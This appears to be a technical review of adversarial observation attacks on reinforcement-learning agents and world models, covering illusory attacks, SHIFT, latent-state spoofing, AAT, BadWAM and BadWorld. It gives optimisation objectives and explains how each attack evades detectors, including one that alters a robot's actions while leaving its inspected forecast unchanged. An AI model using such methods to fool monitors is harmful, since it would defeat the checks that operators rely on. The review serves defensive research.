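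The argument applies only to detectors whose only input is this stream. A second sensor outside the attacker's control, or the true reward, could still reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't receive the true reward after deployment. This is realistic for many robots, since nobody tells a delivery robot at every step how well it is doing.

The researchers use a one-step task to explain how an attack can do harm even if everything looks normal. The environment starts in one of two states, the agent observes which, and it picks one of two actions. The rewards in this table, with zero for a wrong action, reproduce the returns the researchers report.

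| True state | Probability | Reward for the right action | Detectable attack reports | Perfect illusory attack reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 | B | B |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | A | A half the time, B half the time |

With no attack, the average return is $\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. The detectable attack always falsifies the observation, so the agent always chooses wrongly and gets a return of 0. But the agent now observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Over 30 episodes, it would see A about 20 times instead of the expected 10, so simply counting observations would expose the attack.

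The perfect attack reports every A as B and half of the Bs as A. Each kind of lie affects one-third of all episodes, so the agent still observes A one-third of the time, as it should. The agent now chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker reports it honestly. This happens one-third of the time and gives a reward of 1/2, so the average return is 1/6. If the attacker didn't need to avoid detection, it could reduce the return to 0. With a looser limit on the divergence, the attacker can lie more often, and the return falls towards 0.

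The attack depends on the environment being unpredictable. If the task always started in state A, the agent would know that any report of B was false. In an environment with no randomness, every observation follows from the known starting state and the agent's own actions, so a perfect illusory attack is impossible.

### Tests on four control tasks

Longer tasks give the agent more chances to spot a contradiction, but the attacker can avoid contradictions by running a simulation. In CartPole, the pole starts leaning slightly to a random side. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state, which is just as likely as the true one. It then simulates how the false state would change with each action the agent takes, and reports the simulated states instead of the real ones.

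If the real pole leans right, the agent sees a simulated pole leaning left and moves the cart left to get underneath it. The simulated pole straightens up, while the real one leans further right and falls. The agent can't detect the attack by trying an unusual move, because the simulation responds correctly to that move too.

This attack needs no training, but it works only if the starting states are symmetrical, and the mirrored start may not be the most harmful one. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train attackers with a small but non-zero ε. They tested both kinds of attack on CartPole, where the agent must balance a pendulum, and on the simulated walking robots Hopper and HalfCheetah.

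The agent's detector, trained on normal episodes, scored how unusual each step was. A CUSUM rule added up the scores and raised a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The comparison attack was a learned attack from the SA-MDP line of work, which has a perturbation budget but no limit on detectability. Each table entry gives the average return over 1,000 episodes and, in brackets, the share of those episodes the detector flagged.

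| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The SA-MDP attack did the most damage in every task, but the detector nearly always caught it. An older gradient-based attack, which the researchers could run only on CartPole, fared the same. In CartPole the detector flagged every SA-MDP attack even though the pole fell after about nine steps, so short episodes don't explain why it missed the illusory attacks.

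The perfect attacks set off the alarm at almost exactly the false alarm rate, as the theory requires, but the harm they did varied widely between robots. HalfCheetah lost nearly all of its return, while Hopper lost less than a third. The learned attacks harmed Hopper far more than the perfect attacks did, even though the perfect attacks could change each observation by up to five times as much. The mirrored start is evidently a poor choice of perfect attack for Hopper, and a better one may exist.

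The researchers also tested the SA-MDP and learned illusory attacks with the budget cut to a quarter of its original size. The detector still caught the SA-MDP attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, but it caught the illusory attack in at most 1.5%. The smaller illusory attack still made the pole fall after 13 steps and made HalfCheetah run backwards.

The learned attacks satisfy the constraint only approximately. The divergence is too hard to calculate exactly, so the training algorithm instead penalized the attacker for the squared difference between each false observation and the one that normal dynamics would have produced from the previous false observation and the agent's action. It averaged this residual over the last 50 steps and increased the weight of the penalty when the average exceeded the limit. The researchers adjusted the limit in each task to suit the detector's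 sensitivity.

These were therefore adaptive attacks on one particular detector, and another might do better. If the dynamics contain no randomness after the start, a detector with an exact model of them could treat any residual as proof of tampering. It would catch the learned attacks but not the perfect ones, which leave no residual. Real machines are never this predictable, and defenders don't have exact models of them.

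The zeros in the table point to another possible weakness of the attack. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the 1,000 episodes with a learned illusory attack, although about 31 false alarms would have been normal. The attacked sequences apparently looked *more* ordinary than real ones, like the overly small residuals in the car. A defender who collected many episodes could look for scores that are too low as well as too high. This would not expose a single attacked episode, however, because most normal episodes raise no alarm either.

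### Would a person notice?

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed videos to ten graduate-level students who did not know the purpose of the study. Each student watched a normal example of CartPole and of the pendulum, then 42 short clips in random order within each task, and marked the clips in which the system seemed different from the example.

| Clip | Share that viewers marked as different |
|---|---|
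| No attack | 34% |
| Learned illusory attack | 32% |
| SA-MDP attack | 81% |
| Gradient-based attack (CartPole only) | 83% |

People could see that something was wrong in the older attacks, where a pole may jump in ways no real pole would. They flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal clips, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The study is too small to rule out a difference. Each of the first three rows is based on about 120 answers from ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of around ten percentage points. The viewers also marked a third of the normal clips, which suggests they were partly guessing, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. For the videos, the researchers added a penalty on the attack's largest single error, so the viewers saw a slightly different attack from the one the automatic detector faced. Someone who operates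 a machine every day might also do better than a student who has seen it once.

### What the attacker has to know

An illusory attacker needs more than most of the attackers in the earlier experiments. It must know the true state, be able to replace every number the agent observes, and know how the environment responds to each action, because an inaccurate simulation would leave residuals of its own. The experiments supplied this last kind of knowledge by giving the attacker the simulator's own physics engine. The attack on the car suggests that recordings can be enough to learn how a simple, nearly linear machine responds, but they may not be enough for a walking robot that keeps striking the ground.

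To train the learned version, the attacker also has to run the agent's policy many times. Training took 10 hours for the two simpler tasks and 20 for the walking robots. This is somewhat longer than for the SA-MDP attack, but once trained, the two attacks run equally fast. The perfect attack requires only the physics and a symmetrical start, without any training or use of the policy.

The agents in these tests never changed their policies in response to the attacks. An agent could train against illusory attackers, much as ATLA trains against ordinary ones, and learn to choose actions that are safe in several possible true states of the environment. The general problem is very hard because the attacker can react to everything the agent has seen and done, so the number of possible situations grows without limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that finding the agent's best policy is intractable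 in the worst case, even if the agent knows the attacker's strategy. They expect that better protection will have to come partly from hardware, such as a secure connection between the sensors and the agent.

The tasks were also small, with at most 17 values in each observation. Estimating how likely an observation is, given what came before, takes far more data as the observation gets longer. With a standard statistical method, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of values in the observation. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data when there is one value and about 38 times as much when there are 17. The method is impractical for the 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame, and a later attack called SHIFT uses a generative image model instead.

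## Can an attacker fake a consistent sequence of images?

To hide an attack on CartPole, the attacker has to keep four numbers consistent from one step to the next. A false Atari frame must look genuine, show the game in a misleading position and fit the frames before it. Writing rules to produce such frames would be very difficult, but a generative model can learn to produce them from recordings of normal play. An attacker can also make changes to the picture that aren't visible but cause the agent's network to extract false information from it.

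### Generating a false frame

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes SHIFT, an attack that generates false frames with a diffusion model, the same kind of network that DP-DQN and DMBP use to clean observations. The paper argues that these defences did well mainly because earlier attacks barely changed what an image shows. In Pong, for example, SHIFT can move the ball, while pixel noise leaves it where it is and a slight rotation keeps it in the same position relative to the paddles.

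The attacker first trains the diffusion model on normal play, so that it learns to turn random noise into the next frame, given the last four frames and actions. In a tenth of the training examples the attacker leaves out this history, which teaches the same network to produce plausible frames without it. To generate a false frame, the attacker removes noise in five steps and combines the two kinds of prediction at each step:

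$$\Gamma\, n(x, \tau) + (1-\Gamma)\, n(x)$$

Here $x$ is the partly formed frame, $\tau$ is the history, and $n$ is the network's estimate of the noise remaining in the frame, computed first with the history and then without it. A larger $\Gamma$ makes the frame follow the history more closely.

By itself, this would produce something close to the true next frame, which would do little harm. The attacker therefore also steers each step with the victim's policy $\pi$ and its estimates of future reward, $Q$:

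$$x \leftarrow x - g\, \nabla_x\, Q\big(s_t, \pi(x)\big)$$

$Q(s_t, \pi(x))$ is the value, in the true state $s_t$, of the action the agent would take if it received the false frame $x$. The number $g$ sets how strongly the attacker steers the image. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian, and $Q$ is 10 for braking and −50 for driving on. The attacker changes the image to make driving on more likely, which may remove the pedestrian from it.

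Steering can make a frame look unnatural. To correct this, the attacker uses an autoencoder trained on genuine frames. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the attacker adjusts the false frame to reduce the reconstruction error.

This attacker is powerful because it knows the policy and every defence in use, receives the true state in real time, and can replace the whole image. It can also collect data from an untampered copy of the environment. But training the diffusion model doesn't require the victim's policy, so one model per game is enough to attack many agents.

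### The true history or an imagined one

SHIFT has two versions, which differ in the history they give to the diffusion model. SHIFT-O uses the true recent frames, so the false frame stays close to the real scene apart from a misleading detail. In a driving simulator, SHIFT-O kept the street as it was but removed the people at a crossing. In Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road, it added a car to slow the agent down.

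SHIFT-I uses the frames the agent has observed, including the false ones, so each new frame continues an imagined sequence. In the driving simulator, the car appeared to have passed the crossing when it had not yet reached it.

Either version can steer only at the most important moments, when the gap in $Q$ between the best and worst actions is largest. The rest of the time, SHIFT-O can send true frames. SHIFT-I has to keep generating false frames, without steering them, because true frames would be inconsistent with the false ones it has already sent.

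Even SHIFT-I is not fully consistent with what the agent remembers. When it steers a frame, it withholds the agent's latest action from the diffusion model to give the model more freedom. The resulting frame may therefore fit a different action from the one the agent took. For example, a Pong agent that has just moved its paddle up might see the paddle go down. Visual Foresight uses the record of actions and might detect this, but the SHIFT experiments did not include it.

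The researchers' definition of a *history-aligned* frame is also fairly weak. They first match each frame to the nearest one the game could produce. A false frame is aligned if, after this matching, it has any chance, however small, of following the last few observed frames. An illusory attack must also keep the probabilities of whole sequences normal. If an enemy normally appears in 1% of frames, an attacker could show one in every frame and the frames could still be history-aligned, although a detector that counted enemies would soon flag the attack.

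### Damage to agents that clean their observations

In Freeway, a plain DQN agent scores 34.1 when not attacked. The table shows average results over ten games for an agent defended by DP-DQN. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps like those of FGSM and keeps the total change within the budget.

| Attack | Average return | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|
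| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Slowly changing perturbation, budget 15/255 | 28.5 | 9.2% |
| Image rotated by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Making pixel noise change slowly, as in the attacks that GRAD was designed to resist, barely helped the attacker here. Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but caused less harm, probably because SHIFT-O targets actions that are bad in the true state, while rotation changes actions indiscriminately.

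DMBP tests memory more directly because it cleans each observation using earlier estimates. In Pong, the defended agent scored a perfect 21.0 without an attack, −14.0 under SHIFT-O and −20.6 under SHIFT-I. In a separate test on a Pong agent trained with a different algorithm, DMBP kept the return at 20.8 under PGD with a budget of 1/255, but SHIFT-I reduced it to −20.0.

DMBP probably does worse against SHIFT-I than against SHIFT-O because SHIFT-I's imagined frames agree with one another. When SHIFT-O removes or moves an object, the earlier frames still contain some evidence of where it was, whereas under SHIFT-I the earlier frames are consistent with the false one. Limiting the steering to 15% of steps raised the Pong agent's return to −0.6 under SHIFT-O but only to −20.4 under SHIFT-I. Even with this limit, SHIFT-I generates every frame, including those at steps it doesn't steer.

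Two features of the experiments limit what they show about an ordinary Atari agent. The researchers did not stack frames, so each false frame was the policy's entire input. With the usual stack of four, SHIFT-O would have to overcome the influence of up to three true frames, though CopyCAT's success suggests this may not be much of an obstacle. The attack also takes about 0.2 seconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, while a Pong agent that makes 15 decisions a second allows only 0.067 seconds for each. The researchers consider the attack feasible in real time, but against such an agent it would need faster hardware or a faster model; otherwise, the victim would have to make fewer decisions per second.

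### Three aims that conflict

The researchers describe a trilemma in which an attacker wants to change the image's meaning, match the observed history and stay close to the truth, but each existing attack does only two of these well.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Matches the observed history | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
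| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

How close the fake images are to the truth matters because the agent may get a genuine observation from another source. One trusted frame can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the harm is done, because it will show a different situation from the imagined one. But the agent must be able to identify that frame as genuine. If it can only detect that the frame contradicts its history, it may reject the wrong one. Visual Foresight would probably treat the true frame as the attack and act on a forecast made from false frames.

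The trade-off has been observed in existing attacks but not proven, and the researchers leave open whether a better attack could avoid it. In some situations, one probably could. Suppose the attacker removes a pedestrian from the first frame in which he would have been visible and from every later frame. The agent has no memory of him to contradict the false frames, and the rest of the street is accurate. SHIFT-O has difficulty when it removes someone the agent has already seen. Removing an object from the start would be harder in Pong, because the ball is in view for most of the game.

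The measurements support the trade-off less clearly than the definitions do. The researchers measured consistency over time as how far brightness would have to move to turn one false frame into the next. In thousandths, SHIFT-I averaged 0.84 and SHIFT-O 0.89, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, so the two barely differ. The measure also ignores whether the change between frames makes sense. An attacker who repeated one image would get a perfect score of zero, even though an unchanging image contradicts most commands to move.

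Image similarity is no better a measure of closeness to the truth. On a scale where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O scored 0.999 and SHIFT-I 0.990, while PGD with a budget of 15/255 scored only 0.746. Most of a Freeway frame is road, so moving the few pixels that show a car hardly affects the score, even if it causes a car to hit the agent.

### Which detectors did SHIFT evade?

Two of the study's detectors did use history, but only through the same measure of movement between neighbouring frames. One raised an alarm after three unusually large movements in a row, and the other was a CUSUM test. Both missed SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I in Freeway. They also missed a one-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift of the image, as well as PGD and another attack with a budget of 1/255, so they were weak detectors. They did catch the slowly changing perturbation at 15/255.

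Another detector tested whether a diffusion model had produced the image. It adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and measures how closely the result matches the original. Generated images are usually reconstructed more accurately than real ones. In Pong, the detector flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames but only 3.2% of SHIFT-O's and 3.6% of SHIFT-I's. The researchers suspect that steering pushes the false frames away from what the diffusion model would normally produce, so they are reconstructed as poorly as real frames. They trained the detector only on real frames and unsteered generated ones, so a defender who also trained it on steered frames might do better.

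None of these detectors predicts the next frame from past frames and actions, so the SHIFT results don't show how well a prediction-based detector would do. They are still strong evidence against cleaning observations with DP-DQN or DMBP.

### False positions in a world model's code

*LeWorldModel* (2026) provides such a detector. Its world model predicts the latent code of the next camera image, a list of 192 numbers, from the current code and the agent's action. The detector measures *surprise* as the difference between the predicted code and the code of the real image. In three simulated tasks, surprise was consistently higher when an object jumped to a random place than in normal sequences.

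An attacker can falsify the code without visibly changing the image. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, tested this mainly on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The agent receives an image of the goal, considers many sequences of actions, and picks the one whose predicted final code is closest to the goal image's code. Every decision therefore depends on the codes of just two images, the goal and the current camera frame.

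To attack, the researchers first drew the same scene with the block about 17 pixels out of place and computed its code, $z^*$. They then searched for a nearly invisible change to the real image $o$ that would give it almost the same code:

$$\min_{o'} \|E(o') - z^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|o' - o\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$E$ is the network that turns images into codes. The attacker needs its weights, which are public, but does not need access to the prediction model or the planner.

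To see what the false code represented, the researchers trained a separate network to read positions from codes. This network placed the block nearer the false position than the true one in 73% of scenes with an attack budget of 4/255, and in 98% with 8/255. It still placed the agent within a few pixels of the agent's true position. When the attacker altered the camera frames in this way during the task, the agent's success rate fell from 87% to 35% at the smaller budget and 25% at the larger. Random noise of 8/255 had no effect.

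### One false frame or a whole false sequence

Surprise was a very good detector of an isolated false frame. The block seemed to jump 17 pixels and back again, surprise rose to between 23 and 132 times its normal level, and the detector flagged every clip. When the attacker falsified every frame in a consistent way, surprise rose only 2.8 to 5.6 times. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of normal clips, the detector flagged 42–59% of the attacked ones. The main results, from 498 clips, fall within these ranges:

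| Budget | Surprise, one false frame | Clips flagged | Surprise, every frame false | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 23 times normal | 100% | 3.4 times normal | 44% |
| 4/255 | 70 times normal | 100% | 5.4 times normal | 57% |
| 8/255 | 116 times normal | 100% | 5.6 times normal | 59% |

This is the clearest measurement so far of how much a consistent history helps an attacker. It also shows that temporal coherence still gives some protection, since a detector with no information from the images would have flagged only 5% of the attacked clips.

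One likely reason the consistent sequence still caused some surprise is that the attacker reaches the target code only approximately, and the remaining error can vary from frame to frame. The physics of the task may also contribute. The agent pushes the real block, so the false block moves without the agent appearing to touch it. A constant offset hid the deception completely from the robot in the corridor, but it is less convincing when objects collide.

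The attacker in this test ignored the surprise check. Bhosikar and colleagues optimised each frame to match its target code, not to match the prediction. An adaptive attacker could minimise both errors together:

$$\|E(o'_t) - z^*_t\|^2 + \lambda\, \big\|E(o'_t) - P\big(E(o'_{t-1}), a_{t-1}\big)\big\|^2$$

$P$ is the prediction model, and $\lambda$ sets how much importance the attacker gives to stealth. The second term is the surprise that the detector measures. Such an attacker would also need the weights of $P$ and might have to accept a smaller false displacement, but would probably be detected in fewer than 42–59% of clips. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks routinely defeat added detectors.

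The study also measured detection in clips and harm in 300 attempts at the task, so it doesn't show how often an attack both ruined the task and escaped detection. Attacks that cause more surprise may also do more harm, in which case the detector would catch the most harmful attacks more often than its average detection rate suggests.

Speed is another obstacle for an attacker who has to alter live camera frames. The full search takes 0.46 seconds per image on one graphics card. A shorter version takes 0.10 seconds and is almost as effective, placing the block nearer the false position in 70% of scenes, compared with 73% for the full search.

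### An attack the check cannot detect

The attacker can avoid both the time limit and the surprise check by instead altering the *goal image* once, before the task begins. The agent then receives only genuine camera frames, predicts them correctly and pushes the block towards the wrong place. The surprise check cannot detect this at any threshold, because it compares predictions with camera frames and the model never predicts the goal image.

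The researchers tried this attack on all four tasks for which trained versions of the model were available. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. In the last column, the agent received an unperturbed image of the false goal.

| Task | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Image of the false goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a block) | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room (move to a place) | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
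| Reacher (position an arm) | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Cube (move a cube) | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% |

At 8/255, the nearly invisible change did about as much harm as openly giving the agent the wrong goal. In Push-T, the block finished nearer the false goal than the true one in 65% of attempts, so the attacker partly controlled the outcome rather than just confusing the agent. The attack did less harm in Cube, partly because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73% of attempts.

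In the Reacher experiments, the researchers' drawing software placed the floor's chequered pattern differently from the original recordings. This small shift changed the code more than moving the arm did, and it cut the success rate from 56% to 27% even when the picture showed the arm in the correct position. The researchers therefore took their false Reacher goals from real recorded frames. An attacker who draws false scenes could make the same mistake and fail to control where the agent goes.

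LeWorldModel's training does not prevent these attacks either. It encourages the codes as a whole to follow a bell-shaped distribution, but it does not limit how far a small change to one image can move that image's code. Testing new codes against that distribution was not a useful way to detect attacks, because it flagged between 49% and 100% of normal sequences with little movement.

As a defence, Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking the goal image against the first camera frame. This might catch a false background, but a false block position would be harder to detect because the block is supposed to be somewhere else in the goal image. Because the goal image is a single stored file, a defender can also protect it with a digital signature, as long as the image was genuine when it was signed. Live camera frames need protection all the way from the sensor to the agent.

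### Perturbations that depend on earlier ones

An attack can use history without making the observations consistent. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which computes each perturbation from earlier states, actions and perturbations. AAT looks back over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The short window helps it change the next action, and the longer ones help it coordinate perturbations that together lower the agent's return.

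AAT learns from 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks perturbed the agent. To pick out the perturbations worth imitating, it estimates the *advantage* $A$ of each one, meaning how much more harm it does than would be expected in that situation. It then limits extreme estimates:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99, so one perturbation with a wildly overestimated advantage can't dominate the attack.

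In Breakout, the attack reduced a DQN agent's average return from 356 to 6.6 with access to the agent's weights, and to 28.3 without it. In Pong, it takes about 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation, far less than SHIFT. He and colleagues call the perturbations "time-correlated", but they trained the attack only to provoke chosen actions and keep the perturbations small. The training did not reward false observations for fitting together, so the perturbations are not necessarily history-aligned.

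AAT may also need access to the agent's stored frames, which an attacker on the camera feed would lack. The Atari agents take a stack of four frames as input, and AAT produces a perturbation the same size as that input, so it appears to alter stored frames again at every step, as FGSM does.

He and colleagues tested two detectors on 1,000 of the altered states from each of three games. One detector compares each state with natural examples after adding noise to it, and the other checks how strongly the input affects different layers of a network. The detectors caught 35–47% of the states altered by AAT, compared with 77–87% of those altered by FGSM. As the paper describes them, neither detector forecasts the next state or compares a state with earlier ones. The only history they had was the four frames inside each state, and neither looks specifically for contradictions between those frames.

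AAT's use of history doesn't seem to explain its low detection rates. In Pong, the detectors caught 45% and 35% of AAT's states, and 43% and 34% of those from AdvRL-GAN, an earlier attack that, according to He and colleagues, ignores past perturbations. The paper doesn't give the false alarm rates, so it's hard to judge how well AAT was hidden. If false alarms were rare, a defender who tracked the rate of alarms would notice the attack within seconds, even at a 35% detection rate.

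## Can the prediction model itself be attacked?

A defence like Visual Foresight adds a second neural network to the agent, and an attacker can target that network as well as the policy. Even without an attacker, an agent can exploit a prediction model's errors. In *World Models* (2018), an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game found ways of moving that made enemy fireballs vanish, because the model was wrong about situations far from its training data. An attacker who controls observations has more influence over the model than that agent did, since the agent could only choose actions and the attacker can alter thousands of numbers in every frame.

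### What the attacker may want from a forecast

An attacker may try to make the forecast useless, make it agree with a false observation, or make it mislead the policy directly. The table shows how Visual Foresight would respond if the attacker succeeded.

| Aim | What the forecast shows | Likely response of Visual Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Make the forecast useless | Noise or a garbled scene | Raises an alarm and acts on the bad forecast |
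| Make it agree with a false observation | The same false scene as the altered frame | Raises no alarm and acts on the false frame |
| Make it mislead the policy | A nearly correct scene with a faint harmful pattern | Takes the harmful action with or without an alarm |

A useless forecast is easy to notice, but it still does harm because the agent acts on it after the alarm. To make the forecast agree with a false observation, the attacker has to create a false history, such as a ball that has been travelling along the wrong path for several frames. A misleading forecast only needs to contain the kind of pattern that FGSM adds to an ordinary frame, even if it shows nothing false, and it leaves the agent with no safe input to fall back on.

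Lin and colleagues knew of no prediction model that could produce such a forecast. This is weak reassurance, because the attacker only has to find inputs that make an ordinary prediction model produce one.

### The problem an adaptive attacker has to solve

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action $a^*$ at time $t$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each frame from $t-m$ to $t$, so the agent observes and stores $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta_i$. The prediction model $G$ then makes its forecast from altered frames and the agent's own actions:

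$$\hat{x}_t = G(\tilde{x}_{t-m}, \dots, \tilde{x}_{t-1};\; a_{t-m}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The policy $\pi$ must choose $a^*$ on both the observed frame and the forecast. The attacker therefore maximises the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$\max_{\delta_{t-m},\dots,\delta_t} \min\big\{\pi(a^* \mid \tilde{x}_t),\; \pi(a^* \mid \hat{x}_t)\big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\; D_i \le H$$

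Both limits apply to every altered frame. $D_i$ is the difference between the policy's action probabilities on the observed and predicted frames at step $i$, and $H$ is the alarm threshold.

The threshold is a weak obstacle when the agent strongly prefers $a^*$ on both the observed frame and the forecast. If $a^*$ has a probability of at least $p$ on both, $D_t$ can't exceed $2(1-p)$, so with a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.75 on both is enough to avoid an alarm. For example, a Pong agent might give moving up, staying and moving down probabilities of (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) on the observed frame and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) on the forecast. The agent then moves down, and $D_t$ is only 0.1. The threshold mainly restricts the frames that the attacker alters in preparation.

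An attacker with the weights of both networks can use gradients to look for a solution, because the policy and the prediction model are both differentiable. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a^* \mid \hat{x}_t)}{\partial \delta_i} = \frac{\partial \pi(a^* \mid \hat{x}_t)}{\partial \hat{x}_t} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{x}_t}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

The first factor gives the change to the forecast that would most increase the probability of $a^*$. The second gives the effect of each stored pixel on the forecast.

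It is unclear how much of a faint pattern would remain in the prediction model's forecast. The model may copy the pattern along with the unchanging background, as perhaps happened with Tekgul and colleagues' fixed patterns. But Visual Foresight's model compresses the frames before it builds the forecast, which may remove patterns that were irrelevant in training.

The attacker also has to satisfy several constraints within one small perturbation budget. The defence checks each altered frame when it arrives, then uses it in the next $m$ forecasts. With three stored frames ($m = 3$), each perturbation affects four comparisons, and the attacker cannot change it once the agent has stored the frame.

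The attacker also has to start preparing $m$ steps early, before the later true frames exist. It can estimate those frames with its own copy of the prediction model, but it needs to know which actions the agent will take. The games in Lin and colleagues' experiments had 3 to 18 actions, so three steps allow 27 to 5,832 possible sequences. An attacker with the policy's weights can rule out most of them. However, the perturbations may change the agent's actions, and neither the choice of a single action nor the game is differentiable. Gradients can therefore help with a single forecast, but the whole attack also requires planning or trial and error.

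An attacker willing to alter every frame could avoid many of these difficulties. It could use recorded games to compute in advance one fixed pattern that makes the policy choose badly on both observed and predicted frames. No published experiment appears to test this, or any other solution to the joint problem, against Visual Foresight.

### Changing the action but not the imagined future

The closest published attack targets *world-action models*, which predict future images and choose a robot's actions together. Some designers hope to make robots safer by inspecting the imagined future before the robot moves. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, look for a small change to the camera image that alters the robot's actions but leaves the imagined future almost unchanged:

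$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\text{act}}(a^\delta, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{img}}(z^\delta, z) \le \tau$$

Here $a$ and $z$ are the planned actions and imagined future without an attack, and $a^\delta$ and $z^\delta$ are the same outputs under attack. The attacker allows the imagined future to change by at most $\tau$. In practice, the attacker subtracts a penalty for the change instead of enforcing a strict limit.

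At each planning step, the attacker intercepts the camera image, tries perturbations on the model and observes the outputs, so it doesn't need the model's weights. An attack that only tried to change the actions, ignoring the imagined future, reduced one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. Li and colleagues report that a moderate penalty reduced the change in the imagined future while keeping the attack strong. Perturbations computed on one variant of the model also worked on others, with results within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of attacks computed directly on the target.

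This attack is easier than one on Visual Foresight because the attacker alters only the current image and has to preserve a forecast rather than corrupt one through a buffer of old frames. A monitor that checks only the forecast also can't tell whether the robot's actions will lead to the predicted future. If the forecast shows the robot picking up a cup but the robot moves its arm elsewhere, the next genuine images will contradict the forecast. A defender who stored the forecast and compared it with those images might detect the attack, but only after the robot had moved, and only if the attacker didn't falsify those images too.

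The result also depends on how the model uses its forecast. According to *SteerTrace* (2026), some world-action models use all the imagined frames to choose actions, others use a few, and one design uses prediction only during training, so there may be no imagined future to inspect when the robot acts. *SteerTrace* describes its attack as apparently the first to steer such models towards a chosen action with one reusable perturbation. Most earlier attacks on these models only had to make the robot fail, which leaves the attacker many more ways to succeed.

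### Ruining a forecast with one image

There is much stronger evidence that an attacker can make forecasts useless. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) attacked world models that turn one picture, the *context image*, into a video that responds to a user's controls. The models generate the video in short chunks, using earlier chunks as history, so errors can build up.

These models use *flow matching*, a method related to diffusion. During training, the model receives mixtures of a clean chunk $z$ and random noise $n$, and learns to predict the *velocity*, $v = n - z$. To generate a new chunk, it starts from noise and subtracts the predicted velocity in small steps. Suppose a pixel starts at −0.2 and should end at 0.8, so the correct velocity is −1.0. If an attack shrinks the predicted velocity to −0.3, the pixel ends at 0.1 instead. When this happens across the image, the result is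 grey, noisy and badly formed.

The strongest version of BadWorld shrinks the velocity in this way. Including the search over controls, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; \max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(n \mid x+\delta,\, c)\big\|^2$$

where $x$ is the context image, $\eta$ is the perturbation budget and $c$ is a sequence of controls. The attacker doesn't need to know what the correct video would look like. It evaluates the model only at the earliest steps, when the input is almost pure noise whatever the video will show, and uses copies of the altered context image in place of the missing history. The focus on early steps is essential. When Shen and colleagues spread the attack evenly over all steps, most of the damage disappeared.

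The attacker does not know the controls in advance, so the maximisation over $c$ looks for the sequence of controls that most weakens the attack. For Astra, a model controlled by camera movements, each sequence consists of 24 numbers that set the turning, forward and sideways movement for eight frames. A search algorithm draws sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those on which the current perturbation works worst. The attacker then improves the perturbation against these sequences and repeats the process.

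Shen and colleagues tested 100 images per model, with three control sequences for each image and a budget of 0.05. Higher image quality scores are better, while a higher geometric error means objects keep their shape and position less consistently between frames.

| Model | Condition | Image quality | Geometric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | No attack | 0.690 | 0.151 |
| Astra | Random noise | 0.680 | 0.150 |
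| Astra | Velocity attack | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| Astra | Velocity attack with search for hard controls | 0.524 | 0.265 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | No attack | 0.648 | 0.098 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Random noise | 0.647 | 0.101 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Velocity attack | 0.442 | 0.204 |

Searching for hard controls added very little. Even on the ten images that had best resisted the simpler attack, it raised the geometric error only from 0.249 to 0.256. The simpler attack already draws a new random control sequence for every update, which seems to be enough. An attacker who only wants to ruin the forecast may therefore have little need to know the agent's future actions. Knowing them would probably matter much more for producing a particular false forecast.

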